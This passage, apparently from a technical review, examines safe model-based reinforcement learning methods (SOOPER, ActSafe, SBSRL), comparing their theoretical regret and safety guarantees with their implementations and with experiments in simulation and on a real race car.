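A sublinear bound becomes informative once it falls below the trivial one, under which the agent loses the maximum in every episode. Suppose that this maximum and all hidden constants are 1, and use N in place of N log N. For a squared exponential kernel, Srinivas and colleagues give a growth rate of (ln N)^(m+1), which is (ln N)⁷ for the car. The bound then beats the trivial one when

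(ln N)^24.5 · √N < N, or ln N > 49 ln(ln N).

Equality holds at ln N ≈ 275, so the car would need more than 10¹¹⁹ episodes. Using N log N raises the threshold to about 10¹²⁰. The rate of Janz and colleagues is lower by a factor of (ln ln N)⁶, which reduces the threshold to about 10⁸¹.

| Kernel, m = 6 | Γ_N | Without a safety limit (SOMBRL) | With a safety limit (SOOPER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6 ln N | 5 × 10⁵ episodes | 3 × 10¹⁶ episodes |
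| Squared exponential | (ln N)⁷ | 4 × 10⁴¹ episodes | 4 × 10¹¹⁹ episodes |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | N^(6/11) | never | never |

These thresholds are rough estimates calculated from the stated bounds, and no paper named here reports them. Including the real constants, such as C² and 1/δ_c², would raise them further. Even the lowest threshold for SOOPER, which assumes a linear kernel on a bounded set of states, is equivalent to about five billion years of driving in five-second episodes.

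### Why a loose bound does not predict poor performance

An upper bound limits how bad the regret can be, but the true regret may be far lower. For example, the standard bound for GP-UCB, the optimistic algorithm for problems with a single choice, is of order Γ√N. This bound is not sublinear for Matérn kernels in general, although the algorithm worked well in practice. Whitehouse and colleagues later proved that GP-UCB's regret is sublinear for every Matérn kernel with ν above 1/2, if one regularisation parameter is adjusted to the kernel's smoothness.

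*Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) lowered the bound again, to about √N for sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels. This result holds when the unknown function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, which SOOPER's theory does not assume, but the idea behind it is still relevant. Γ is the most information that any set of measurements could provide. GP-UCB gathers much less because it soon concentrates its measurements near the best choice. A car that has found a good route also repeats it, so Γ probably overstates how much uncertainty the car encounters.

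Tighter bounds on Γ have already relaxed the condition on SOOPER without any change to the algorithm. With the Matérn rate that Srinivas and colleagues published in 2009, ν would have to exceed 3m(m + 1), which is 126 for the car instead of 18. The lower bounds of Janz and colleagues rule out tightening the bounds on Γ further, except in the constants. Any other improvement has to come from lowering the exponent 7/2 or from replacing Γ with the information the agent actually gathers.

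A better exponent would greatly lower the threshold. For problems with a single choice, Whitehouse and colleagues mention more complicated algorithms with regret of order √(ΓN). If SOOPER had a bound of that form, the threshold for the squared exponential kernel would fall from 10⁸¹ episodes to about 140,000, assuming the sharper rate and constants of 1.

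## Differences between the analysed algorithm and the code

The program that Wendl and colleagues ran on the race car has the same structure as the algorithm in their theorems. It tests each action the same way, trains its policy in a planning MDP and adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward. But most of the components are different, partly because exact Gaussian processes are too slow for this much data. A hundred drives of 300 steps give 30,000 inputs, so the kernel matrix K_n has 900 million entries, and the agent would have to factorise it again after every drive. For the two million transitions in one of their offline datasets, the matrix alone would take up 32 terabytes.

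| Component | Analysed SOOPER | Implemented SOOPER | Effect on the guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Calibrated kernel model | Ensemble of neural networks | Neither theorem applies unless the ensemble is calibrated |
| Learned policy π_n | Exact maximum of the objective | Fixed number of actor-critic updates | Safety is unaffected, but regret can grow linearly |
| Cost estimate Q_n | Exact | Learned by a neural network | Costs can exceed the budget by the network's error |
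| Reward and cost functions | Known | Learned | Both theorems survive if these models are calibrated too |
| Cost of an episode | Discounted | Undiscounted in the evaluation | The safety theorem does not cover the reported cost |
| Prior policy | Safe under every plausible model | Trained with SPiDR or MOPO | Safety depends on how good the trained prior is |

The last column takes each change on its own and leaves aside the gap in the safety proof for noisy dynamics.

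### Coefficients that the proofs require

Take a car with five state coordinates and two controls between −1 and 1. Let γ = 0.99, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, and let rewards, costs and the kernel be at most 1. The penalty in the safety test then has the coefficient

λ_pessimism = 99 · (1 + √5) · 2 / 0.1 ≈ 6,400.

With a budget of 1, an action whose uncertainty is 0.01 fails the test, because it adds 64 to Q_n even if the rest of the drive is perfectly predictable. If every step has the same uncertainty, the discounted sum is 100 times larger, and the uncertainty per step must be below 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. A Gaussian process needs the equivalent of 20 billion measurements at one input to reach this level there, which is about 11 years of driving at 60 steps a second. Until then, the prior policy drives the car, so the agent stays safe but hardly improves.

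The exploration bonus has two coefficients. The first, λ_explore, is six times λ_pessimism in this example, or about 38,000. The second, λ_expand, equals 3η_n, where

η_n = ( L_r + L_f γ / (σ(1 − γ)) ) · D_A C (2 + λ_pessimism)² λ_pessimism / ( (1 − γ) δ_c ).

L_r and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the reward and the dynamics, and D_A = 2√2 is the largest distance between two actions. The first bracket bounds how much reward the car loses when the prior's action replaces that of the best safe policy π*. The remaining factors bound how often this happens. λ_pessimism appears roughly cubed, with one factor from the penalty in the test and two from the proof's switch from simulated drives to real ones and back. C is the constant from the regret bound that grows as the prior's actions become less random.

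| Quantity | Prior with standard deviation 0.5 | Prior with standard deviation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ_pessimism | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| λ_explore | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| C, with p_max = 1 | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 7 × 10⁴² |
| λ_expand, with L_r = L_f = 1 and δ_c = 0.1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁶¹ |

The task reward of a whole drive is at most 100 here. With a bonus weight of 3 × 10²⁵, the task reward affects the choice between two policies only if their accumulated uncertainties differ by less than about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. The agent would in effect ignore its task and only explore, as ActSafe does in its first stage. The weight for the more precise prior exceeds the limit of about 3 × 10³⁸ for single-precision numbers, the usual format for neural networks.

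Nobody can calculate λ_expand for a real task, because it contains the safety gap δ_c, which depends on the unknown policy π*. The highest probability density of π*, p_max, is unknown for the same reason, although a designer could cap it by restricting the policies under consideration. Guessing too low a value for δ_c keeps the proof valid, since it only makes the bonus larger. But with Gaussian noise the gap is usually not positive, so no low guess works. DOPE avoids this because its bonus uses only the baseline's safety gap, which the agent knows.

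### The coefficients in the experiments

The paper's text does not give the coefficients used in the experiments or the number of networks in the ensemble, though these can in principle be checked in the open-source implementation that Wendl and colleagues have released. The coefficients must be far below their theoretical values, because in the experiments the learned policy drove for much of the time and relied on the prior less and less. With λ_pessimism = 6,400 and a budget of 1, this would require the networks' predictions of the next state to agree to within about a millionth at every step.

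λ_pessimism affects safety, whereas the other two coefficients affect only the regret. If λ_pessimism is too small, Q_n may be lower than the prior's true cost, and the test can let a dangerous action through. Theorem 1 holds for any policy π_n, and so for any bonus, but if the bonus is too small, the objective is no longer an upper bound on what π* could earn, and the regret proof fails.

A coefficient below the theoretical value can be large enough for a particular car. If the prior corrects prediction errors within ten steps, for example, a factor of about 10 can replace the 99, and λ_pessimism falls to about 650. Without the factor 1 + √5, which does not appear in the derivation by Vignola and colleagues, it falls further to 200. Proving that such a value is sufficient would require showing that the prior corrects errors this quickly on the real car.

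The project's website also shows an earlier form of the objective, which weights the expansion bonus at step t by √(γ^t) instead of γ^t. For γ = 0.99, this makes the bonus 4.5 times as large at step 300. The safety test on the website omits the factor γ^t in front of Q_n. This factor is at most 1, so omitting it makes the test stricter, and the safety argument still applies.

### An ensemble instead of a Gaussian process

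An ensemble is several neural networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Each network predicts the next state and the size of the noise. Wendl and colleagues use the standard deviation across the networks' predictions as the epistemic uncertainty σ_n. If five networks predict speeds of 1.98, 1.99, 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 metres per second after a familiar turn, the standard deviation is 0.014. If they predict 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3 and 2.3 after an unfamiliar turn, it is 0.28.

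The standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions measures how much the networks disagree, which is not always how wrong they are. For example, the tyres might start to slip at 2.5 metres per second when no drive so far has been faster than 2.0. At the higher speed, all five networks may extend the pattern they have learned and predict that the car will turn by 0.50 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the car actually turns by 0.30, the error is 20 standard deviations, far outside bounds with β = 2. The predictive uncertainty of a Gaussian process with a common kernel grows again far from its data, but training an ensemble does not force the networks to disagree there.

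Such overconfidence can break the safety guarantee. It also weakens exploration, because a region wrongly treated as familiar gets no bonus. If the car goes there anyway, the new data will correct the model, but only after the drive, when the damage may already have occurred.

Wendl et al. and As et al. both point to a recalibration method by Kuleshov et al. (2018). It measures how often the true values in held-out data fall within the predicted intervals, then adjusts the intervals until these frequencies match the stated confidence levels. This corrects the average coverage on data like the held-out data. With 30,000 held-out transitions, 95 per cent coverage still leaves 1,500 outside the bounds, while the theorems allow none. The held-out drives also come from policies the agent has already used. A planner looking for a faster route will leave the region those drives cover, and recalibration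 gives little evidence that the bounds hold outside it.

Wendl and colleagues report that the ensemble gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice. Their evidence is mostly indirect. Costs stayed within the budget during learning, but a cautious prior or a large λ_pessimism could produce that result even with a poorly calibrated ensemble. A more direct test would compare the size of the prediction errors with σ_n in each new drive before adding its data to the model, especially in states far from all earlier drives.

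### Approximate planning

The regret proof assumes that π_n exactly maximises the objective. In the code, the agent trains π_n with an actor-critic method based on MBPO, a model-based algorithm from 2019. An actor network chooses actions, and a critic network estimates their long-term value. The agent generates simulated drives with the ensemble, then adjusts the critic so that its estimate at each step matches the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next step. It adjusts the actor to favour actions with high estimated value. After a fixed number of updates, the agent uses the resulting policy, whether or not it maximises the objective.

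If π_n falls short of the maximum by ε_n, the bound on the loss in episode n increases by ε_n. The regret bound therefore still holds if the planning errors shrink fast enough. For example, errors of ε_n = 1/√n add at most 2√N in total. But with a fixed number of updates there is no reason for the errors to shrink like this, and a constant error of 0.5 adds 500 over 1,000 episodes. The theoretical coefficients would make the problem much worse, because ε_n is the error in the whole objective, including the bonus. A planner within one per cent of a maximum of 10²⁵ could still earn no task reward.

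Safety depends on Q_n, which the agent also learns with a critic. If this critic underestimates the true Q_n by at most e, an action that passes the test satisfies the correct condition for a budget of d + e, so the expected cost is at most d + e. Testing against d − e would restore the guarantee, but the designer would have to know e for every state the car might visit.

Planning also requires memory that the policy lacks. Whether a simulated drive ends in a handover depends on how much of the budget the car has already used. Two cars can be at the same place with the same speed when one has used 0.1 of a budget of 1 and the other has used 0.9. The first may enter the gap between the tyres, while the second would trigger the handover by doing so. Wendl and colleagues write π_n as a function of the state alone, so both cars must choose actions in the same way. To treat them differently, the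 policy would need the running cost and the step number as further inputs.

### Learned rewards and costs

The main proofs assume that the agent knows the reward and cost functions and learns only the dynamics, but in the experiments it learns all three. Wendl and colleagues sketch an extension of the proofs in which the agent also has calibrated error bounds for the reward and cost, and plans with the highest plausible value of each. If one kernel suits all the functions, λ_pessimism increases by β_n (from about 6,400 to 6,402 in the example), and the growth rate of the regret bound stays the same.

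This extension does not cover the race car. It requires the cost function to have a bounded norm in the kernel's function space, which contains only continuous functions if the kernel is continuous. The car's cost jumps at the edge of a tyre. The jump does not affect the safety proof if the agent knows the cost function, but if the agent has to learn it, there is no finite norm bound from which to calculate β_n. The errors will tend to be largest near the edge of the tyre, where the test depends most on an accurate cost.

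The running total c_{<t} is less of a problem because the agent can add up the costs it measures during the drive, so only Q_n depends on the learned cost function.

### Discounted limits and undiscounted measurements

Theorem 1 limits the discounted cost, but Wendl and colleagues report undiscounted costs. Because costs are never negative, discounting cannot increase their total. If both use the same limit d, a policy whose undiscounted cost is within d therefore also meets the discounted limit over the same steps.

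A limit on the discounted cost does not guarantee the same limit on the undiscounted cost. With γ = 0.99, a car that scrapes along a wall at a cost of 0.01 per step for 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of just under 1 and an undiscounted cost of 10. In the worst case, all the cost comes at the end of the drive, so guaranteeing an undiscounted limit from the discounted theorem alone would require dividing the budget by about 20 for drives of 300 steps and by about 23,000 for drives of 1,000 steps. The low undiscounted costs in the experiments are therefore an empirical result and do not follow from the theorem.

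Wendl and colleagues estimate these costs from batches of 128 trajectories unless they state otherwise. A batch's average cost can be below the limit even if the expected cost is above it. For example, suppose the limit is 0.1, each collision has a cost of 1, and a policy has one collision in 12 per cent of its drives and none in the rest. About one batch in five would contain 12 collisions or fewer and appear safe.

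### How SPiDR and MOPO produce a prior policy

The theory assumes a safe prior policy, but in practice it has to be trained. For the experiments that move from one simulator to another, Wendl and colleagues train it with SPiDR, a 2025 method by Yarden As and others. SPiDR uses domain randomisation, which means training in many versions of a simulator with different physical parameters. For a cart that has to swing up a pole, they vary the pole's length by up to 0.1 in either direction and the strength of the motor by up to 1. The more the next states predicted by these versions differ, the more SPiDR adds to the cost at that step, so the policy learns to avoid situations in which the outcome depends strongly on the unknown parameters.

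SPiDR's penalty has the same form as the one in Q_n, with disagreement between simulators in place of σ_n. By the value-difference lemma, the resulting policy is safe on the real system if a known multiple of the disagreement is at least as large as the gap between simulator and reality, and if the penalty is large enough. The first condition is plausible for the cart, where the simulator versions differ from the true system only in the parameters that were varied. It is more doubtful for the simulated race car, because the prior is trained in a model that ignores the forces between tyres and ground, while the evaluation uses one that includes them. If every version of the simulator leaves out skidding, the disagreement can be small on a fast turn where the real car would skid.

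MOPO, a 2020 method by Tianhe Yu and others, needs recorded data instead of a simulator. It fits a model to the data and subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from the reward, so the policy avoids situations the data do not cover. Wendl and colleagues also add the uncertainty to the cost and enforce the limit with a primal-dual (Lagrangian) method. They trained one prior this way on two million transitions from a simulated navigation task. For the real car, they used 25,000 transitions (roughly ten minutes of data), which they had collected with a policy trained in simulation.

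With an offline prior, the two safety mechanisms may fail in the same situations. If the recorded drives contain no skids, the model behind the prior may be overconfident in fast turns. The ensemble that computes Q_n starts from similar information and may make the same mistake. The test would then allow a fast turn because it predicts that the prior could still bring the car back to safety, although the prior has never learned to handle a skid.

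Test drives can show whether a prior meets the budget from its usual starting positions. If a drive costs at most 1 and the budget is 0.1, 29 drives in a row without any cost are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it does. But SOOPER does not protect the system during these drives. The regret bound also requires that, from every state, the prior's expected cost is no higher than that of π*. Test drives cannot confirm this, because they reach few of these states and the cost of π* is unknown.

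The regret proof also requires the prior to draw its actions from a bell curve with a fixed width. Actor-critic methods usually train a policy whose bell curve varies in width with the state and often narrows during training. C then depends on the narrowest width in any state. If the car always takes the prior's average action, as is common after training, no finite C exists.

### ActSafe with images

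ActSafe took a similar step before SOOPER. Its theorem assumes a Gaussian process, and the paper reports safe and efficient exploration with such a model. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe combines the algorithm with Dreamer-type world models. These compress each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and learn to predict the next latent state and the reward. The agent can then plan using predicted latent states, without generating images.

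As and colleagues note that their guarantees extend to any well-calibrated model, including a neural network. For a latent state, it is unclear what this condition means. A car's true position exists independently of the model, so one can ask whether the error bounds contain it. The latent state is a product of training, and the same numbers can mean something different after the agent retrains the part of the model that compresses the images. ActSafe builds its set of plausible models by intersecting error bounds from successive episodes, which isn't valid if the numbers have changed meaning between them. The Lipschitz constants in its safety test would also have to hold for dynamics that the network has defined.

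In the image-based tasks, As and colleagues claim significantly fewer violations of the limit than other methods, whereas the theorem guarantees none. They report a single violation in their three navigation tasks with rare rewards. Neither result shows whether the world model's uncertainty was accurate.

SOOPER's version for images keeps more of the original structure. Wendl and colleagues first train a policy on images from a simulator with altered dynamics. They then learn a dynamics model on the outputs of the policy's encoder, the part of the network that compresses the images. If the encoder stays fixed, the same images give the same latent state in every episode. The input is three successive images, because a single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving. The theorems would still require the next latent state to depend only on the present one and the action, apart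 from Gaussian noise. This is a further assumption about the encoder, because a network trained to choose good actions may discard details needed to predict what happens next.

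## Comparative experiments in simulation and on a race car

The theorems do not cover the agents as implemented, so only experiments can show whether they stay within their safety limits. The experiments closest to the theory use Gaussian processes on two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. The rest use neural networks, and some of these were run on a real car.

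### Gaussian processes on two small tasks

As and colleagues let ActSafe explore for ten episodes without the task reward, then used the learned model to plan the swing-up. For the pendulum, the cost at each step was the amount by which its angular speed exceeded 6, and the budget was zero. For the cart, the cost was its distance beyond a band of 0.5 on either side of the centre, and the budget was 0.75. ActSafe incurred no cost during exploration on either task. A version of ActSafe that planned with the mean model alone and OPAX, an exploration algorithm with no safety limit, both lacked pessimism and did incur costs. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward than either of them achieved.

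The pendulum's budget of zero is unusually strict because it does not allow even one bad run. No policy can meet this limit under the unbounded Gaussian noise that ActSafe's theorem assumes, so the theorem does not apply to this test, although ActSafe passed it.

Vignola and colleagues ran SBSRL on the same two tasks with 30 sampled dynamics functions and five random seeds. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the limit only to the mean model exceeded it on both tasks.

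The theorem requires each sample to be a fixed function, so a sample that predicts too little friction does so throughout the drive. To save computation, the main experiments instead drew a new random error at every step. Independent errors partly cancel, so 100 errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 add up to about 0.1, while an error of 0.01 repeated 100 times adds up to 1. The simulated drives therefore spread out less, which probably makes the safety test more lenient.

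A separate test compared this shortcut with two ways of sampling fixed functions. Neither the shortcut nor drawing the functions once before learning, as in the theorem, led to any violations. Drawing new functions from the updated model in each episode led to small violations on the cart. All three versions scored about −275 on the cart and between −185 and −196 on the pendulum.

Vignola and colleagues report two measures of violation on the cart, both averaged over the five seeds. The largest average excess over a batch of five evaluation trajectories was 0.0057, and the largest excess in a single trajectory was 0.0254. Each standard deviation is about √5 times the mean, which is possible with five seeds only if four of the values are zero. The remaining seed must therefore have exceeded the limit by about 0.03 on average in its worst batch and by about 0.13 in its worst trajectory.

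### Exploring with and without the task reward

Wendl and colleagues criticise ActSafe's separate exploration stage as wasteful, and a pendulum test by Vignola and colleagues supports this criticism. SBSRL reached an optimal policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes before optimising for reward. In SBSRL's first episode, the policy with the highest predicted reward was already informative enough, so the exploration constraint made little difference.

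The separate stage did better when rewards were rare. In three tasks from SafetyGym, a 2019 collection of simulated robot tasks, As and colleagues changed the reward so that it gave little guidance from a distance. In one, the robot earned a reward for approaching its goal only within 0.45 of it, and in another it had to come within 0.1 of a button to earn anything. ActSafe clearly outperformed an agent that followed only the task reward, since that agent had no reward to follow until it happened to get close.

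A harder version of the cart task rewarded the agent only when the pole was up and the cart centred, and penalized large actions. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and had a cost budget of 100. Agents that explored at random or followed only the reward failed to learn a useful policy. An agent with an uncertainty bonus succeeded, but ActSafe obtained more reward.

This last comparison goes against the argument for a single objective, because the bonus agent explores in much the same way as SOOPER. But the bonus agent's result depends on the weight of its bonus, and a different weight might have reversed the ranking.

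### Five simulated tasks with altered dynamics

Wendl and colleagues mainly tested whether SOOPER could improve a policy trained in an inaccurate simulator. They trained each prior policy under altered dynamics, then continued learning under the true ones. Three of the five tasks come from RWRL, a benchmark that adds safety limits and changes in dynamics to standard control problems. The other two are a SafetyGym navigation task and a simulated version of the race car.

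| Task | Source of cost | Difference in the prior's training simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | Cart position outside its limits | Pole length varied by up to 0.1, motor strength by up to 1 |
| Walk on two legs | Joints moving too fast | Torso length varied by up to 0.1, motor strength by up to 5 |
| Walk with a humanoid body | Joints outside their limits | Friction varied by up to 0.05, hip motors by up to 20 or 60 |
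| Steer a robot to a series of goals | Hitting or pushing vases, entering hazard zones | Motor strengths varied by up to 0.2 and 0.1 |
| Drive a car to a goal behind obstacles | Kinetic energy in collisions, leaving the arena | No forces between tyres and ground |

The comparison includes four other methods. SAILR, like SOOPER, can intervene during a drive, and blocks actions that add too much risk. The other three change the policy only between drives:

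- **CRPO** updates the policy to raise the reward while the estimated cost is within the limit, and to lower the cost when it is not.
- **The primal-dual method** is the Lagrangian approach, with its adjustable penalty on costs.
- **The log-barrier method** adds a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit. In theory, this keeps every policy during learning within the limit.

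CRPO and the primal-dual method have no safety guarantee during learning. Wendl and colleagues included them because engineers would normally use such methods to fine-tune a policy from a simulator. For each task, they started these methods from the same prior policy as SOOPER, so a better prior cannot explain SOOPER's results.

Each method ran with five seeds, and each estimate of reward and cost came from a batch of 128 trajectories. The main comparison uses the largest cost recorded during training and the improvement over the prior at the end. SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks. In their introduction, Wendl and colleagues write that it substantially outperformed the other methods, but when they discuss this comparison they say only that its reward was on a par with or better than that of the methods that also met the limit. They show the results as charts and give no numbers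 for individual tasks.

The largest recorded cost is a demanding measure, because one bad policy update is enough to fail. It also puts methods that work close to the limit at a disadvantage. Suppose the limit is 25, a policy's true expected cost is 24 and the estimate from each batch has a standard error of 1. About one estimate in six will exceed 25, so the largest of 100 estimates will almost certainly exceed the limit even though the policy is safe. A primal-dual method tends towards the limit by design, while SOOPER's pessimism keeps it further away. One therefore has to look at the size of an excess to tell a small one due to estimation error from a serious failure.

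Wendl and colleagues also combined SOOPER's safety test with a different planner, CRPO, to separate the effect of the test from that of SOOPER's planning. This combination stayed safe during learning, but it learned more slowly and reached lower rewards than SOOPER on all tasks. This suggests that the test accounts for most of the safety and that training in the planning MDP accounts for much of the reward. SOOPER's extra components added little computing time, as it processed about as many steps per second as the other model-based methods.

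### Starting from images or recorded data

Camera images make the problem harder because the agent must also learn which visual features matter. For the cart task, Wendl and colleagues used 64 by 64 pixel greyscale images and trained the prior policy with DrQ, an existing method. SOOPER met the cost limit and came close to the best reward. According to their project page, it was the only method in this comparison to meet the limit throughout learning.

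In its main image experiments, ActSafe had no pretrained policy. As and colleagues instead let every method collect data for 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour. This is only 4 per cent of the 5 million training steps, but it is still 200 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The experiments therefore test safety only after this initial period, during which a robot that learned this way would need supervision or a protected area.

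These tests used navigation tasks from SafetyGym with a cost limit of 25 per episode. After each round of training, As and colleagues estimated reward and cost from 50 episodes. The main comparison covers ten seeds. ActSafe had much lower costs but slightly lower rewards than LAMBDA, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. BSRP-Lag, which also plans with a learned world model, generally did worse than both methods on reward and safety. ActSafe also had fewer violations than CPO, a widely used algorithm without a learned model.

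Part of ActSafe's advantage over LAMBDA may come from the optimiser. ActSafe uses a log barrier, while LAMBDA uses an augmented Lagrangian. In a separate test, As and colleagues found that the log barrier led to far fewer unsafe episodes than the augmented Lagrangian. The comparison with LAMBDA therefore does not isolate the effect of ActSafe's exploration.

SOOPER can also start from recorded data when no simulator is available. Wendl and colleagues trained a prior on 2 million transitions from a SafetyGym navigation task and gave it to all methods. SOOPER earned more reward than the others and stayed within the limit. A real robot taking 60 steps a second would need more than nine hours to record that much data.

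Vignola and colleagues later used SOOPER as a comparison method in a larger experiment with neural networks, covering five tasks: navigation, the simulated car, the cart, a humanoid and a four-legged robot. For each task, they trained on the same recorded data with five seeds, then continued training each result online with five more seeds, which gave 25 runs. They took SOOPER's prior policy and cost estimates from the same offline training that produced SBSRL's starting point.

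SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and earned more reward than the other safe methods. MBPO, which both programs build on, has no pessimism and exceeded the limit on some tasks, which confirms that the limit made a difference there.

SBSRL earned higher rewards than SOOPER in these tests, even though its theorem bounds only the simple regret, while SOOPER's bounds the cumulative regret. However, neither theorem covers the programs tested. Vignola and colleagues describe their neural-network version as a heuristic that does not inherit the guarantees. It used five networks, far fewer than the number of samples in the theorem.

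### Trials on the real car

Wendl and colleagues started SOOPER from a prior trained in a physics simulator and continued training on the remote-controlled car at 60 control steps a second. They used five seeds. By the end, SOOPER's reward was roughly twice the prior's, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

The doubled reward could mean that the car arrived sooner or that it reached the goal in twice as many drives, and the average reward does not distinguish between the two. Part of the reward is the reduction in distance to the goal, which can add up to no more than the starting distance. The car also receives 1 for every step it spends within 0.3 of the goal, so this bonus dominates on a long drive. If a drive lasts 300 steps, a car that arrives at step 200 and stays there earns about 100 from the bonus, while one that arrives at step 100 earns about 200.

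In a second trial, Wendl and colleagues replaced the simulator-trained prior with one trained on 25,000 transitions from the car itself. They again used five seeds and report that SOOPER met the limit and learned a near-optimal policy. The safety claim rests on measured costs, but near-optimality is harder to check because nobody knows the best safe policy for the real car, and a reward curve that levels off could also mean the agent has stopped exploring.

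Vignola and colleagues used the same set-up for SBSRL, with 75 episodes and three seeds. They also began with 25,000 real transitions, collected by a safe but mediocre policy. Because the car's commands and measurements are delayed, they gave the agent a short history of both, 45 numbers in all, instead of only the current state. SBSRL earned more reward than its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit. A version that applied the limit to the average of the networks' cost estimates, instead of to each estimate, had higher costs during training.

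The car could touch a tyre and still stay within the limit, because Vignola and colleagues defined the cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions and chose a budget of 15 to allow light contact. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so hitting a tyre at 2 metres per second incurs four times the cost of hitting it at 1 metre per second. This cost suits a toy car among tyres, where a gentle touch does no damage, but a robot working near people might need a different one because even light contact could be unacceptable.

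### Evidence from outside the original group

The 25 runs per task by Vignola and colleagues are a useful second test of SOOPER but not an independent replication, because four of the six people who wrote the SOOPER paper, including both first authors, also worked on SBSRL. They know how to run SOOPER properly, so they are less likely to get a poor result by misusing it. But the two papers also share code, simulators and tuning habits, and an error in any of these could affect both. ActSafe comes from the same circle of researchers at ETH Zurich.

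ActSafe and SOOPER both passed peer review for the machine learning conference ICLR. Reviewers assess the argument and the design of the experiments, but they rarely repeat the training runs. The code for ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL is public, so other groups could repeat them. The simulated tasks would be the easiest to repeat. For SBSRL, one of these experiments takes less than 90 minutes on a single graphics card.

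Results from another group also support the general approach of using a backup. Agha, Kayalibay and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Under Constraints with Model-Based Actor-Critic and Safety Filters*, address the problem that policies trained with a cost constraint often violate it while they are still learning. Their method, CASE, adds a safety filter that computes a backup by planning, whereas SOOPER trains its backup policy in advance. CASE had fewer violations during learning than other recent constrained model-based methods. Agha and colleagues claim to reduce violations but do not guarantee that there will be none, so their results do not test SOOPER's safety rule or its regret bound.

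### What averages and five runs can establish

The average cost over a batch of trajectories is the right quantity to compare with a limit on the expected cost, but it can stay below the limit even when one run is very bad. If the limit is 25 and 127 of 128 trajectories cost 15 each, the robot can spend all 1,000 steps of the last one in a hazard zone, at a cost of 1,000, and the policy still passes with an average of 22.7. Also reporting the highest cost of any single trajectory, as Vignola and colleagues do in their comparison of sampling methods, would make such a run visible.

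Averaging over seeds can hide a failure in the same way. If three cars have costs of 0, 0 and 45 in the same episode, their average is 15, which is exactly the budget in the SBSRL trial. Both hardware trials report the standard error, which does not show the spread of individual runs. With five seeds, the standard deviation is 2.2 times the standard error. For example, if the average cost is 10, the standard error is 2 and individual results follow a bell curve, about 13 per cent of them would exceed a limit of 15, even though the average is well below it.

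The number of seeds limits the conclusions even when every run is safe. Since δ applies to a whole training run, a test of the guarantee has to count runs, not episodes. If each run contains a violation with probability p, five runs are all safe with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is about 5 per cent at p = 0.45. Five safe runs therefore rule out only violation rates above about 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

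| Independent runs, all safe | 95% upper bound on the rate of unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |

Checking a guarantee with δ = 0.05 would therefore take 59 training runs without a violation. SOOPER was tested on five tasks with five seeds each. These 25 runs give an upper bound of 11 per cent on the average probability of a violation over the five tasks, but the bound for any one task is 45 per cent. Vignola and colleagues provide stronger evidence with 25 runs per task, though these runs share five starting points. If a violation depends mainly on a poor starting point, the effective number of runs is closer to five. The 75 episodes of a run on the car are not independent tests either, because each policy builds on the same data and model as the one before.

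These bounds are based only on the number of runs. Someone with other good reasons to trust the method can reasonably expect a much lower rate of violations. For example, a method that always uses 30 per cent of its cost budget is less likely to exceed it in the next run than one that always uses 98 per cent.

The reward measure in the five-task comparison has a different weakness, because improvement at the end of training reflects only simple regret. A learning curve also shows cumulative regret, the area between the curve and the best safe reward. In simulation, one can estimate that best reward by training much longer, but on the real car it is unknown, so the hardware trials can show improvement over the prior but cannot measure regret.

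## Sensitivity to bonus size, pessimism and prior policy

Wendl and colleagues measured cumulative regret in one simulated task, swinging up a pole on a cart. They repeated the training with exploration bonuses of different sizes and compared the average regret per episode, R(N)/N. An intermediate size gave the lowest regret. With smaller bonuses, the agent explored too little to expand what it could do safely. With larger ones, it spent many episodes on informative behaviour that earned little reward. Bonus size mattered less as the number of episodes grew.

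SOOPER's objective contains two bonus weights, λ_explore and λ_expand, which both multiply the same uncertainty ‖σ_n‖. Only their sum affects the policy, so weights of 1 and 4 produce the same agent as weights of 4 and 1. Wendl and colleagues varied the two weights together.

The weights have separate meanings only in the regret proof. λ_explore offsets errors in the predicted value of a drive, and λ_expand offsets the reward lost when the safety test blocks the best safe policy π*.

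Because the weights act as a single weight, the cart test cannot show whether a small bonus failed because of too little exploration or too little expansion. Repeating the test without a safety limit would help, since any loss from a small bonus would then come only from too little exploration.

### Why a large bonus matters less over time

The earlier example of three drives shows how a single best bonus size can arise. The gap between the tyres earns 9, the wide loop 5 and weaving on open floor 3, and the agent is allowed to use the gap after ten drives of weaving. That example ignored that weaving becomes less informative with each repetition. Suppose its accumulated uncertainty is 2/√k on the k-th drive, and ignore the bonuses for the other two routes. With a bonus weight of λ, the agent prefers weaving to the loop while 3 + 2λ/√k > 5, that is, while k < λ². Once the gap is allowed, the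 agent prefers weaving to the gap only while k < λ²/9.

| Bonus weight λ | Drives spent weaving | Average regret after 100 episodes | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 44 | 2.6 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 100 | up to 1,111 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.67 |

With λ = 2, the agent stops weaving after three drives and stays on the loop for good, so its average regret never falls below 4. A bonus that is too large only wastes a number of episodes that is fixed for a given λ and grows with its square. The differences between the three larger weights therefore shrink as learning continues. Wendl and colleagues also explain their result on the cart by saying that the loss from over-exploration fades with more episodes.

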